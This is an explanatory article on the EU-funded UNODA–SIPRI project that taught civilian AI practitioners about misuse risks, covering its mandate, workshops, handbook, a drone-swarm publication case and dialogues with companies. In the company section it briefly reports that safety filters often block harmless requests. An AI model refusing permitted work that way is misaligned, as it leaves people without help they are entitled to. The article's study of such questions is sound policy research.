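# The UNODA–SIPRI Project on Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security

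## Why the project was created, and its mandate and funding

Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security was an educational project for the civilian AI community, meaning the people and organisations in companies, universities and civil society that research, develop or deploy AI for non-military purposes. It ran from early 2023 with funding from the European Union. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the part of the UN Secretariat that supports disarmament and arms control, led the project. UNODA's partner was the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and arms control. They wanted the civilian AI community to understand how others could use its work to threaten international peace and security, and to address those risks while the work was still under way.

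### The problem

Arms control specialists call a technology dual-use when it has both civilian and military uses. More broadly, the term covers anything with an intended good use and an unintended harmful one. The broader sense fits this project better because much of the harm it addresses is not military. When SIPRI announced the project, it listed political disinformation, cyberattacks and terrorism alongside military operations.

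The project's papers nearly always pair two other terms, diversion and misuse. Diversion is the transfer of civilian technology to users or purposes that its makers did not have in mind. Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology in ways that its makers did not intend and would find harmful. In arms trade policy, officials commonly use "diversion" for weapons that end up with unauthorised users.

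The fullest statement of the problem is in *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security*, the project document that the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, submitted to the Council of the EU in October 2022. The first of its two examples is the armed group ISIS, which fitted recreational drones with weapons and used them in Syria. The second is the generative adversarial network, a method that trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones. Propagandists can use this method to make deepfakes for disinformation campaigns.

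The drone is the weaker example for a project about AI, because it is a physical object and the document presents the case as one from the related field of robotics. A seller can refuse an order for a drone, and customs can stop the shipment. A generative adversarial network is a published method, so misusing it takes only a computer and either the code or a good description.

The European External Action Service gave three reasons why AI is harder to control than other dual-use technology:

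- Algorithms and data are intangible and change quickly, so authorities have trouble controlling their transfer.
- Private companies lead the research and need to protect their proprietary algorithms.
- The expertise and equipment for repurposing AI are available around the world.

Companies' secrecy hinders outside scrutiny, but it also keeps their algorithms away from people who would misuse them, a benefit the document does not discuss. The document's other two reasons seem strongest for openly published research.

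The document also says that people who work on civilian AI are "too often unaware" of what the diversion and misuse of their work could mean for international security, or that they hesitate to join discussions in arms control circles. This claim is a large part of the case for an educational project, but the document gives no source or figures for it. SIPRI's launch announcement attributed the finding to UNODA and SIPRI's own earlier research, again without figures. The claim may well be right, but neither text shows how widespread the lack of awareness was.

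The proposed remedy was responsible innovation, which means identifying, evaluating and reducing the possible harms of research or a product during its development and release. States cannot easily stop an algorithm at a border, but the people who make it can decide what to build, what to publish and whom to supply. The document lists risk assessment, designing risks out of a product, care over publication, compliance with export controls and checks on customers. It calls responsible innovation a "self-governance mechanism", so it depends on practitioners choosing to use it. Vincent Boulanin, who directed the project at SIPRI, said at the launch that states could not deal with the misuse of civilian technology on their own, and that AI developers "can serve as a first line of defence".

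The Council approved the project just before the public boom in generative AI, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The mandate refers to civilian AI research and innovation in general, so it covered the new systems without rewording.

### From military AI to civilian AI

In 2018, several years before the project began, UN Secretary-General António Guterres identified responsible innovation as a way for academia, companies and governments to reduce the risks that new technologies pose to peace and security. SIPRI's project page, *Responsible innovation in AI for peace and security*, gives his call as the project's background.

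In November 2020, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards, 2020) applied the idea of responsible research and innovation to the military use of AI and the humanitarian and strategic risks that may come with it. The paper examined how this approach could help achieve arms control objectives. It recommended that the arms control community draw universities and companies into governing the risks of military AI by building on existing responsible-AI initiatives and existing systems for export control and compliance.

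UNODA and SIPRI also ran an earlier joint project on responsible innovation in AI for disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation. UNODA (2022) reported it complete on 21 December 2022, about a month after the EU approved the new one. UNODA had separately run small pilot activities with students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). According to the European External Action Service, the two organisations' earlier work had shown that any effective effort would have to engage STEM students before they left education.

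Boulanin and colleagues had written about the dangers of armed forces adopting AI. The 2022 documents turn to civilian AI and the danger of "irresponsible actors", including malicious non-state groups, taking up work that others did for peaceful purposes. The audience also changed, from arms control specialists to engineers, students and their teachers. There was also a diplomatic reason for the shift. The European External Action Service observed that arms control bodies were already considering lethal autonomous weapons, whereas existing efforts might be insufficient against the diversion of civilian research.

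It is unclear whether the mandate covers a state's army that adapts a civilian model for targeting. SIPRI's announcement lists military operations among the possible misuses of civilian AI, but the EU's documents never define an irresponsible actor. The Council may have left the term undefined because a definition would have obliged it to take a position on the conduct of states.

### The Council Decision

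The Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states meet, adopted Decision (CFSP) 2022/2269 under the Common Foreign and Security Policy on 18 November 2022. The decision is based on two articles of the Treaty on European Union. Article 28(1) lets the Council act where the international situation calls for operational action by the Union, and Article 31(1) makes unanimity the normal rule for foreign policy decisions. The project is therefore part of the EU's external action, unlike the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which is based chiefly on the EU's powers over the internal market.

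The Council of the European Union tied the project to three existing policies in the preamble to its *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022). These were the EU's 2016 global strategy for foreign and security policy; the European Commission's 2018 communication on AI, which made "responsible AI" the guiding principle of EU support for research; and a 2018 strategy against illicit firearms and small arms. The firearms strategy has little to do with AI, but it covers diversion, terrorism and changing technology.

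The project aims to get people who work on civilian AI more involved in reducing the risks of diversion and misuse. The Council asked it to spread understanding of how choices in developing and releasing AI research affect those risks, and to promote processes, methods and tools for responsible innovation. It was also to connect civilian work on responsible AI with intergovernmental work on disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation. The Decision sets no target for reducing misuse itself, which would be very hard to measure.

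Under Article 1(3), the project's activities "are not intended to establish any new standards, principles or regulation", or to enter areas within the competence of member states. UNODA and SIPRI could teach existing rules and recommend good practice, but they had no mandate to write or enforce a code of conduct. The clause probably made unanimous agreement easier, but it also meant that a company or laboratory could ignore everything the project produced without consequence.

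The budget was EUR 1,782,285.71, or a little under EUR 600,000 a year over the planned 36 months. The Decision does not break this down between UNODA and SIPRI or by activity. The AI project has the largest budget of the three listed under emerging technologies in the European External Action Service's *Annex to the 2025 Annual Progress Report*, which lists the EU's decisions on non-proliferation and disarmament in force in 2025. A 36-month UNODA programme on small arms received EUR 4,524,465.05, about two and a half times as much.

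The High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, was responsible for implementing the Decision. UNODA carried out the project with SIPRI's support. The European Commission supervised the spending and signed a contribution agreement with UNODA, which had to make the EU's support visible. UNODA and SIPRI had to submit joint quarterly reports, which the High Representative used to report to the Council. The Council's evaluation therefore relied on the implementers' own reports. The Decision does not require an independent evaluation or publication of the quarterly reports.

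The Council changed little in the text it received. The European External Action Service's *Proposal of the High Representative of the Union* (2022), the draft of the legal articles, leaves the budget blank and has UNODA alone write the quarterly reports. The Council filled in the sum, added SIPRI as joint author of the reports, and narrowed the clause on standards to protect the competence of "Member States" rather than "States". It left the annex, which describes the project in detail, unchanged. In the official Polish text, the Council of the European Union's *Decyzja Rady (WPZiB) 2022/2269* (2022), the annex has the same strands, outputs and duration as the October project document. It also still refers to the competence of states in general, so it differs slightly from the article on this point.

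### Activities and people

The annex divides the work into three projects. One was to produce educational material for the civilian AI community: a handbook, a podcast and a series of blog posts. Another was to bring the subject into the training of future practitioners through workshops for STEM students and educators from different regions. The third covered dialogues among experts, roundtables with companies, a public report and events to spread the results. The workshops and dialogues would use the educational material, and their participants would help improve it, especially where language or context might limit its use in the Global South. The planners also promised surveys before and after the educational activities to show the activities' value.

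Charles Ovink, a political affairs officer, was responsible for the project at UNODA. His counterpart at SIPRI was Boulanin, who heads the institute's programme on the governance of AI. SIPRI also lists Kolja Brockmann, Alexander Blanchard and Jules Palayer as research staff. Boulanin and Brockmann had both written the 2020 report, so there was a good deal of continuity between the military and civilian phases of the work.

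An advisory board gave expert guidance. On the project's website, UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, its role is "purely consultative": members could inform decisions but did not make them. Five are professors:

- Raja Chatila, a roboticist at Sorbonne Université in Paris
- Frank Dignum, who works on socially aware AI at Umeå University in Sweden
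- Edson Prestes, a roboticist at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil
- Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University
- Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI

The sixth member, Abhishek Gupta, worked on responsible AI at the Boston Consulting Group and founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. He was the only member with a post in industry. He died during the project, and UNODA names no replacement. Prestes is the only member based outside Europe and North America, although SIPRI describes the board as professors "from all over the world".

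### The extension and the end of the project

The project as a whole had difficulty with geographical reach. On 17 October 2025 UNODA asked the EU to extend the project without additional funding. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2539* (2025) granted the request on 11 December, extending the term from 36 to 39 months, to 31 March 2026. The contribution agreement must therefore date from about the end of December 2022, so the extension came only weeks before the original term ran out.

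The reason given for the three-month extension was "substantial challenges in ensuring appropriate diversity", caused partly by growing difficulty in securing visas for participants from the Global South. The Council did not specify which countries' visas were hard to obtain or how many people had missed events. The project's design had made it vulnerable to visa problems, because the annex paired each regional workshop with a university in the EU. UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025) places the four student workshops in Malmö, Tallinn, Lisbon and Brussels, with a further workshop in New York, so participants from Africa, Asia or Latin America had to travel to Europe or the United States. For the extra three months, UNODA planned an event for AI practitioners and policymakers in a region of the Global South.

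There is no sign of a renewal. The European External Action Service records the three-month extension and lists no successor among the decisions in force in 2025, though a decision adopted in 2026 would not appear there. UNODA's website for the project has no closing notice or news of a second phase. SIPRI's *Emerging military and security technologies* still lists responsible research and innovation as an ongoing initiative, but this is a research theme, not evidence of new EU funding. The EU-funded project most likely ended when its mandate expired on 31 March 2026.

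## Student workshops and the handbook

### Why students came first

UNODA and SIPRI aimed much of their teaching at master's and doctoral students, who would soon decide for themselves what to build and publish. The European External Action Service expected this teaching to "ensure", in the long term, that the students who went on to shape AI knew how others might misuse their work and had basic tools to prevent it. This was an ambitious goal for a few two-day workshops, though more plausible if participants passed the material on. The planners hoped for a network of educators and students who would promote the material at professional conferences and lend technical expertise to intergovernmental talks, such as those on lethal autonomous weapons.

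Universities seem to have left a gap for the project to fill. Righetti and Boulanin write in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) that most technical universities offer no dedicated classes on responsible research and innovation and do not make students aware of dual-use risks. Existing ethics classes are often separate from engineering courses, and students can see them as unrelated to engineering practice. The article gives no figures, and it is not fully independent of the project, since the EU grant supported it and Righetti sits on the advisory board. The project's final report, *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), likewise found that academic efforts to make responsible AI a normal part of teaching "remain limited".

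Righetti and Boulanin recommend teaching dual-use risk inside core robotics courses, for example while students design a robot for a particular purpose. The project's workshops took place outside any degree course, so they could test material for such teaching but not replace it.

### How a workshop ran

UNODA's call for the Brussels workshop limited applications to students of AI, robotics or a related subject at universities in Europe, Africa, Central or South America, the Middle East, Asia or Oceania. Students applied through an online form, and the organisers chose among them by motivation and for a mix of regions, genders, disciplines and career plans. Applicants needed no background in AI ethics or international security, and the workshop required no work outside its two days. The project paid for travel and accommodation for students from elsewhere, and everyone who completed the workshop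 received a UN certificate.

These terms made it easy for newcomers to take part. But choosing participants by motivation probably favored students already interested in peace and security, who were also more likely to apply. Students who had never considered the misuse of their work were the project's main concern, but they had less reason to apply.

In Tallinn, the organisers used seminars and live polls to introduce responsible AI, the security implications of misuse, and the international rules and institutions involved. Participants then did their own risk assessments and challenged one another's ideas. SIPRI describes similar exercises in Lisbon.

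The scenario exercise borrowed its format from military planning and computer security. A red team works out how someone could misuse a piece of civilian AI, and a blue team looks for ways to prevent it. This is a sensible way to teach engineers about misuse, because they are trained to look for faults in a system, but a person who misuses a system usually needs it to work well. UNODA's reports on the workshops do not include the scenarios or the teams' answers, so it is hard to judge how realistic the exercise was.

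### From Malmö to New York

| Place | Date | University partner | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malmö | 16–17 November 2023 | Malmö University and Umeå University | 24 from 17 countries |
| Tallinn | 14–15 February 2024 | Tallinn University of Technology | 18 from 13 countries |
| Lisbon | 6–7 June 2024 | Instituto Superior Técnico | 18 from 11 countries |
| Brussels | 20–21 November 2024 | AI Experience Centre, Vrije Universiteit Brussel | No figure given |
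| New York | 8–9 May 2025 | New York University | No figure given |

The first three workshops reached 60 students, and UNODA's lists of their countries include 29 different ones. China and India appear on all three lists. Egypt, at the Tallinn workshop, is the only African country listed, although the Malmö list omits two of that workshop's 17 countries. The Lisbon group had eight women and ten men. UNODA gives no such breakdown for the other two workshops.

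INESC-ID, a Portuguese computing research institute, helped to host the Lisbon workshop. Its announcement, *Educational Workshop on Responsible AI for Peace and Security (UNODA)*, gave a registration deadline of 29 May, eight days before the workshop began on 6 June. That left very little time to obtain a visa, so some of the students from countries such as India, Syria and Viet Nam may already have been living in Europe.

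The New York event included educators and researchers as well as students. On the first day, at New York University, participants discussed ways to bring dual-use risks into science and engineering courses and compared how they taught the subject. On the second day, at UN headquarters, they met officials and diplomats, including Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, and Maritza Chan Valverde, who chaired the General Assembly committee that handles disarmament. The New York University centres that hosted the event with UNODA and SIPRI counted it as three days because there was a public discussion the day before. Its programme included a talk for non-specialists on how large language models work and why they make things up.

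The planners wanted four regional workshops and one international one. Each regional workshop was to pair an EU university with a prominent university from Latin America and the Caribbean, North America, Africa, or Asia and the Pacific. UNODA and SIPRI held the planned number of events. Boulanin and colleagues count five in-person workshops for graduate students, apparently including New York. But UNODA names no partner university from outside the EU for any of the four European workshops, and Malmö's second partner was also Swedish. Instead of pairing universities across regions, the organisers recruited a mixed international group each time.

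Mixed groups have the advantage that a student from Indonesia could work through a scenario with students from Iran and Estonia. But a partner university in Africa or Latin America would have had staff who knew the material and could teach it again the following year. A single student who returns home with a certificate is much less likely to change a university course. The New York event came closer to the planned international workshop, where educators and students would exchange experience and improve the teaching activities.

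### Teaching staff and the Global South

The planners had intended educators to attend the regional workshops alongside students, but UNODA and SIPRI mostly met them separately, at four roundtables by Boulanin and colleagues' count. One took place at Instituto Superior Técnico on 5 June 2024, the day before the Lisbon workshop and just after a European conference on trustworthy AI. AI researchers, AI curriculum specialists and people who work on governance discussed how to make peace and security a normal part of AI training. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

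The rule protects speakers, but it still allows organisers to publish conclusions. In its account, UNODA lists the topics and praises the participants' commitment, but does not name any course that they agreed to change or any obstacle that they identified. This is a significant omission because the project depended on teachers to spread its material.

The Council of the European Union intended the three-month extension to allow for an event in the Global South, which would make up some of the geographical shortfall. No public record shows that the event took place, though UNODA may have held it without reporting it.

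### The missing survey results

UNODA's reports on the workshops contain no results from the surveys the planners had promised. Boulanin and colleagues name desk research and the project's own events as sources for the final report, but don't mention surveys. UNODA and SIPRI may have carried out the surveys and sent the results to the EU in their quarterly reports.

Students from many countries attended the workshops, and at least in Tallinn and Lisbon they practised assessing risks. Nothing published shows how much they learned or whether any of them later handled a project differently.

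Surveys on the first and last day could have answered part of the first question, although people tend to feel well informed at the end of a good workshop. Measuring later behaviour would require a follow-up after a year or two. The organisers could ask former participants whether they had assessed the risks of a paper before publishing it, held back some code or raised the subject with a supervisor. They could also ask rejected applicants the same questions. These applicants would be a useful, if imperfect, comparison group because they had also wanted to attend.

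### The handbook

The *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer, 2025) is meant to give AI practitioners "basic knowledge and means" to understand, evaluate and reduce the risks of diversion and misuse during research and innovation. UNODA published it on 31 July 2025. It is for educators who want course material and for individual readers.

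All five workshops took place before the handbook was published, although the planners had expected participants to work from it. UNODA says it and SIPRI worked with practitioners "to test and develop" the educational material, so students seem to have tried out parts of it in draft. That should have improved the handbook, but the late publication left only five months of the project's original term, or eight with the extension, to persuade universities to use it.

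The handbook opens with a short general chapter, UNODA's *Introduction* (2025), on pages 1–4. The practical chapter, UNODA's *Responsible innovation for peace and security* (2025), is a how-to guide on pages 43–63. The 38 pages between them presumably hold most of the background that the project document assigned to the handbook. This was to include:

- how decisions about developing and releasing research affect the risk of misuse
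- the relevant international law and export control obligations
- the safety and security questions under discussion in military, disarmament and arms control circles

The planners also wanted example processes and tools, such as methods for assessing a technology's impact and templates for risk assessment. They thought UNODA and SIPRI could build on existing methods, including an EU expert group's assessment list for trustworthy AI and a recommended practice from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) for assessing how autonomous systems affect human well-being.

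Export control is binding, unlike the voluntary advice in the rest of the handbook, so a student who ignores that advice may still need to know about it. Governments require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, and a researcher can break the law without meaning any harm. Righetti and Boulanin expect most roboticists to have to judge at some point whether these rules cover their work. Some funders may also ask them to map the possible consequences of a project.

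UNODA's catalogue offers the handbook only in English, even though Boulanin and colleagues complain in their final report that civil society's material on responsible AI is mostly in English.

There is very little evidence that universities have adopted the handbook. UNODA's *Doing Innovation Responsibly* (2025) mentions it in a report on outreach to researchers at a robotics conference in Seoul and at Princeton University that autumn. Righetti and Boulanin recommend the project's educational material to robotics teachers, but one of them helped write the handbook and the other advised the project. Neither source names a course that uses the handbook. Universities often take a year or more to change a curriculum, so the lack of early adopters does not show that teachers have rejected it.

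### Deciding whether to publish a drone-swarm algorithm

Righetti and Boulanin's article is a good example of the reasoning that the project promoted. They apply a standard risk management procedure to open research in robotics, identifying and analysing a risk, evaluating it and then reducing it.

Suppose a university researcher has written an algorithm that lets twenty small drones divide up an area and search it without a central controller. She wrote it to find survivors after earthquakes. She wants to publish a paper and put the code online, where anyone could download it.

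She begins by asking what could go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The well-known general scenarios are military operations, terrorist attacks, crime and surveillance. Likelihood is harder to estimate. Righetti and Boulanin consider swarming easier to misuse than surgical robotics, for instance, and a mature software package easier than a theoretical paper. Likelihood also depends on the form of release, because poorly documented code is hard even for experts to reuse. To assess harm, she considers who or what would suffer and whether the damage would be local or widespread, could happen repeatedly, and would follow directly from the misuse.

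Ukrainian manufacturers already use Betaflight, open-source software for flying small drones, in their attack drones. ISIS has used open-source control software as well as commercial drones. The researcher may well welcome the first use and be horrified by the second. Righetti and Boulanin point out that military use is not necessarily misuse, but open release makes the code available to both kinds of user.

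Next she evaluates the risk. The article's example risk matrix scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two scores. A paper with simulations might score 1 for likelihood and 3 for severity, giving a risk score of 3, while a tested package that runs on cheap drones might score 2 and 3, giving 6.

Both results expose a flaw in the matrix. The grid labels a score of 3 as medium risk, but the key beneath it labels 3 as low and places 6 in both the medium and high bands. This matters because a low risk may need no action, whereas a high risk calls for drastic measures. Another problem is that multiplication gives an unlikely disaster the same score as a very likely nuisance. The matrix is useful for making a research group discuss its assumptions, but the group should not base its decision on the score alone.

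The researcher can then accept the risk, avoid it by not publishing, reduce it, or transfer it by alerting her colleagues or the government. She also has to weigh the benefits of openness. Other groups could check her results, poorly funded laboratories could build on them, and rescue services might get better tools sooner. People will disagree about this balance, so Righetti and Boulanin advise her to consult a range of people, including those misuse might affect, and to be open about her reasons.

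If she decides to reduce the risk, she has several options between full openness and secrecy:

- **Leave out some details.** She could publish the mathematics and the simulations but not the settings that make the algorithm work on real drones.
- **Release in stages.** The paper could come first, then the simulator, then the flight code, with time in between to watch for misuse. OpenAI released its language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in this way.
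- **Control access.** Research groups would identify themselves, state their purpose and agree to terms before they received the code. Gene synthesis companies already make similar checks on customers.
- **Limit what the software does.** A public version might handle only three or four drones.
- **Add technical safeguards.** The software could refuse to fly in certain areas, or detect tampering.
- **Set licence conditions.** The robot maker Boston Dynamics prohibits customers from weaponising its general-purpose robots.

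Some of these options protect an algorithm better than others. Anyone with the full source code and some skill can remove a limit on the number of drones or a ban on flying in certain areas. A licence gives the researcher grounds to refuse updates or sue, but neither will deter an armed group. Controlled access and leaving out details are more promising because the most useful material is not published. They work only while nobody leaks or reproduces that material, and they also exclude some honest users.

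Righetti and Boulanin's list of factors omits what an attacker can already download, which could change the whole assessment. If comparable swarm software is freely available, withholding this package would put rescuers at some disadvantage and protect almost nobody. If hers is the first that runs reliably on cheap drones, the case for caution is much stronger. She can still release the code later if she waits, but she cannot recall it once others have copied it.

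She could reasonably publish the paper and the simulations openly and give the flight-ready code only to groups she can identify. Even with this plan, she would have to check whether export control law requires a licence before sharing the code abroad.

### Why caution does not pay

Righetti and Boulanin find that roboticists have no incentive to assess risks before they upload software to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, or present at a conference. In biology and medicine, the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv screen papers for security and health risks. Righetti and Boulanin report no such screening on arXiv, where roboticists post their papers.

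Academic careers depend heavily on publications, citations and software that other people use. A researcher who holds back code may lose all three, and she will get no credit if her caution prevents an attack, because nobody will know. A rival may also publish something similar a month later.

Righetti and Boulanin propose changing these rewards. Funders could make a risk assessment a condition of a grant. Journals and conferences could treat a serious assessment as a scientific contribution and send it for peer review. Professional societies could provide checklists and help laboratories set up review boards. Righetti and Boulanin admit that mandatory assessment may need a consensus that is hard to reach, whereas awards for good work on risk would be easy to introduce. Heads of laboratories can act on their own, for instance by holding a seminar on misuse or discussing it with the students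 they supervise.

The article's most contentious proposal is that the robotics community should sort research into risk levels, as life scientists do with biosafety. Low-risk work would face no extra requirements, and mainstream journals and conferences would refuse work in an "unacceptable" category. Righetti and Boulanin recognise that laboratories, companies or governments could use such a system as a pretext for closing off research, and want clear rules against that.

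They also suggest that a professional body keep a systematic record of real cases in which people have misused robotics. This may be their most useful proposal for the researcher with the drone swarm, who now has only a handful of well-known cases to use in estimating how likely misuse is.

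## Dialogues with companies and experts, and public outreach

The workshops were mainly for people who had not yet started their careers. UNODA and SIPRI also wanted to reach those who already develop AI or make policy on it, so they held closed meetings and public events, and produced a podcast and a blog. They delivered almost exactly as many of each as planned.

| Format | Planned | Delivered |
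|---|---|---|
| Closed dialogues among experts | Up to 7 | 7 |
| Public dialogues or panels | 2 | 2 |
| Private-sector roundtables | Up to 6 | 6 |
| Podcast episodes | About 10 | 10 |
| Blog posts | 9–10 | 10 |
| Briefings to spread the results | Number left open | 3 |

*Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, Ovink's final post on the project's blog, gives all the totals for what the project delivered. Boulanin and colleagues give the same totals for the dialogues, panels and roundtables. They also thank more than 200 experts who contributed at different stages.

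The dialogues brought together people from universities, companies, civil society and government, whereas the roundtables were for companies. UNODA's event reports describe only the first of the closed dialogues, held online on 13 and 14 September 2023. According to UNODA's *AI experts from around the world connect for a multi-stakeholder dialogue* (2023), 15 experts identified ways to misuse civilian AI and discussed how aware its developers were of the danger. They thought that AI practitioners needed much broader education on the subject, and that physical, digital and political risks were converging.

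The European External Action Service had also wanted the experts to consider forming a network that could sustain itself after the project ended. Neither Ovink's list of outputs nor the final report mentions such a network.

### Remarks without names

The closed meetings were held under the Chatham House Rule, so the organisers could not reveal who said what. Company employees can speak more frankly on these terms, especially about weaknesses in their own products. But outsiders cannot check the findings against a transcript or ask speakers what they meant.

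Boulanin and colleagues write that the largest AI companies prefer light regulation by national governments to regulation through the UN. They base this on a series of online roundtables in spring 2025, and state that the views expressed there are not attributable. They also cite public statements by OpenAI and Google, so readers can check part of the claim.

They cite no such documents for what small firms told them. They also do not give the number of small firms that took part, their countries or what they sold. The Chatham House Rule would have allowed a summary of these facts, and without one readers cannot judge how typical the firms were.

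### The expert poll

The most precise evidence from the dialogues comes from a small poll in which Boulanin and colleagues asked invited experts to rate their concern about three kinds of AI misuse from 0 to 5. The poll also asked whether generative AI was "game-changing" in each domain, meaning that it introduced new threats. Experts who disagreed could answer that it mainly expanded existing threats, for instance by letting more people carry out an attack, or that it changed their typical character, for instance by making attacks harder to trace.

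| Answer | Cyberattacks (digital domain) | Physical attacks | Political misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern: 5 | 9 | 1 | 14 |
| Concern: 4 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Concern: 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Concern: 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *Respondents* | *15* | *14* | *15* |
| Game-changing | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Mainly expands existing threats | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Changes the character of threats | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| *Respondents* | *14* | *11* | *15* |

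The average level of concern was 4.9 for political misuse (surveillance, deception and persuasion), 4.4 for cyberattacks and 3.7 for physical attacks. Nearly all respondents gave political misuse the highest rating, yet only eight of 15 thought that generative AI had introduced new political threats. These answers are compatible because propaganda is very old, but cheaper propaganda could still do a great deal of harm.

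With so few respondents, the difference between nine "game-changing" answers for the digital domain and eight for the political one is not meaningful. The organisers chose whom to invite and do not break down the answers by profession or region. The poll is reasonable evidence that this group worried most about political misuse, but not of what AI experts in general believe.

Boulanin and colleagues do not date the poll. It had at most 15 respondents, the same number of people who attended the September 2023 dialogue, so it may come from that meeting. If so, the answers about the "latest advances" in generative AI were two years old at publication. Some respondents might have rated cyberattacks higher after August 2025, when Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to plan and carry out parts of an extortion campaign.

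In the discussion after the poll, AI specialists tended to stress what a new system could do, while specialists in a particular threat compared it with earlier technology. Boulanin and colleagues find the same split in the literature on biological weapons. AI researchers worry that a model could supply missing knowledge, while biosecurity experts point out that an attacker also needs money, skill and the intent to use such a weapon.

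### Large companies and disclosure

Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Anthropic and Boston Dynamics were among the companies that took part in the project. Boulanin and colleagues describe how the major AI developers test their models with benchmarks (standard sets of questions) or with red teams that try to make a model do something harmful. The companies then add safeguards, which may include filtering a chatbot's answers, checking users' identities, limiting the number of requests, monitoring use and cutting off people who break the rules.

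The companies reported that they had detected or quickly stopped many forms of misuse. This claim is hard to assess without figures for the attempts that succeeded, which the companies may not have either. They also admitted that filters often block harmless requests because they are too sensitive to certain words, and can delay answers because a second AI system has to run alongside the first.

Testers cannot foresee everything either. For GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's red teams focused on malware and misleading political content. Once the models were in use, the company also found people using them to write spam for a dubious medical product and to role-play racist fantasies.

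In one closed dialogue, representatives of several major companies said they did not want to publish more about their tests and safeguards because too much detail could show an attacker how to get around them. They preferred to share such details with one another and with government bodies such as the national AI safety institutes. For exchanges among companies, they favoured the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023.

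Independent experts have called for companies to disclose more about what they test, how they test it and how the results affect their decisions. Boulanin and colleagues find that companies still publish only very general information, with few technical details about, for example, whether a model could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. Companies' terms of service also discourage outsiders from running their own tests or make such tests practically impossible.

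The companies have good reason to keep the exact test questions and the workings of their filters secret. They have much less reason to withhold facts such as whether outside experts ran a test, how long they had, or what result would have stopped a release. These facts would help an attacker little, but researchers need them to judge whether a company's assurances are credible. Confidential reports to a government institute would help in countries where such an institute exists and has enough expertise.

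### Small firms and checklists

Small and medium-sized firms make up the largest share of Europe's AI industry. Those that Boulanin and colleagues consulted commonly said dual-use risk was rarely a top priority and that they felt far less equipped than major companies to deal with it. They asked for checklists, self-assessments and basic user-screening procedures that a firm without a compliance department could use.

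This seems a sensible request. A checklist can remind a firm to find out who is buying its product and why, although it will not reveal kinds of misuse nobody has thought of.

In a post for the project's blog, SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann points out that export control compliance officers already train staff, check customers and look for warning signs. They also use technology readiness levels, a scale of how close a technology is to practical use, to help separate basic research from applied work. He recommends that they work with ethics boards, with which they often have no contact. Together they could examine sales that need no export licence but still raise human rights concerns, such as some sales of facial recognition. Brockmann's advice suits a university or a large company better than a firm of ten people, which probably has neither a compliance officer nor an ethics board.

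The European External Action Service expected the roundtables to help companies build responsible innovation into their existing risk management. Boulanin and colleagues do not name a company that changed its procedures because of the meetings. Even if one had, it would be hard to separate the project's influence from that of new laws and public pressure.

### Public events

One of the two public panels was a webinar on what AI developers could learn from biosafety and biosecurity. SIPRI dates it to 24 April 2024, although UNODA did not post its notice until 29 May. The speakers included Eleonore Pauwels, who studies the security implications of combining AI with biotechnology. UNODA published a recording but no written conclusions.

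In an essay for the Indian think tank ORF, Ovink explains the interest in biology. In 2022, researchers revealed that they had adapted a model for predicting the toxicity of new drugs to design toxic molecules instead, and that it had suggested 40,000 in six hours. Ovink argues that life scientists recognise such risks partly because they have a long history of working with arms control experts, which AI developers lack.

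The comparison is limited because someone who wants to use a toxic molecule still has to make it, so governments can watch for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment, whereas a deepfake requires no such supplies.

The other public panel was probably the discussion at New York University on 7 May 2025, the day before the workshop there. The organisers had planned both public dialogues as online meetings, but this one took place in person and included a tour of a robotics laboratory.

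UNODA and SIPRI also brought the subject to diplomats. On 18 October 2024, they and the EU held a side event at the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. More than 60 people attended, though UNODA does not report how many were diplomats. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told the audience that companies were ready to act responsibly. According to UNODA's summary, he presented the companies' work with the US government as a sign that industry accepted the need for regulatory limits.

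Kerstin Vignard of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory was more sceptical. She objected to the idea that innovation is inherently fragile or beneficial, and called for robust regulatory standards. She also thought that many researchers did not know that policymakers wanted to work with them. Her last point suggests that the arms control community is partly responsible for the gap the project was trying to close.

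The largest audience UNODA reports was in July 2025 at AI for Good, the International Telecommunication Union's annual summit in Geneva. More than 200 people heard Ovink, Jules Palayer of SIPRI and Vivianne Manlai of the Talos Network argue that change had to start with educating AI practitioners.

### The podcast and the blog

Ovink and Boulanin launched their podcast in October 2023, according to UNODA's *Want to learn more about AI and peace and security?* (2023). UNODA's full list of episodes, *Not so peaceful technology?*, includes interviews with the linguist Emily Bender on the risks of large language models and with Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind on the company's safety framework. The planners had also suggested export control compliance and checks on customers as themes, but no episode summary mentions either.

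The April 2024 episode with Brendan Schulman, head of policy at Boston Dynamics, deals with the risk that a buyer could mount a gun on Spot, the company's four-legged robot, which can climb stairs and open doors. In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robotics companies pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots.

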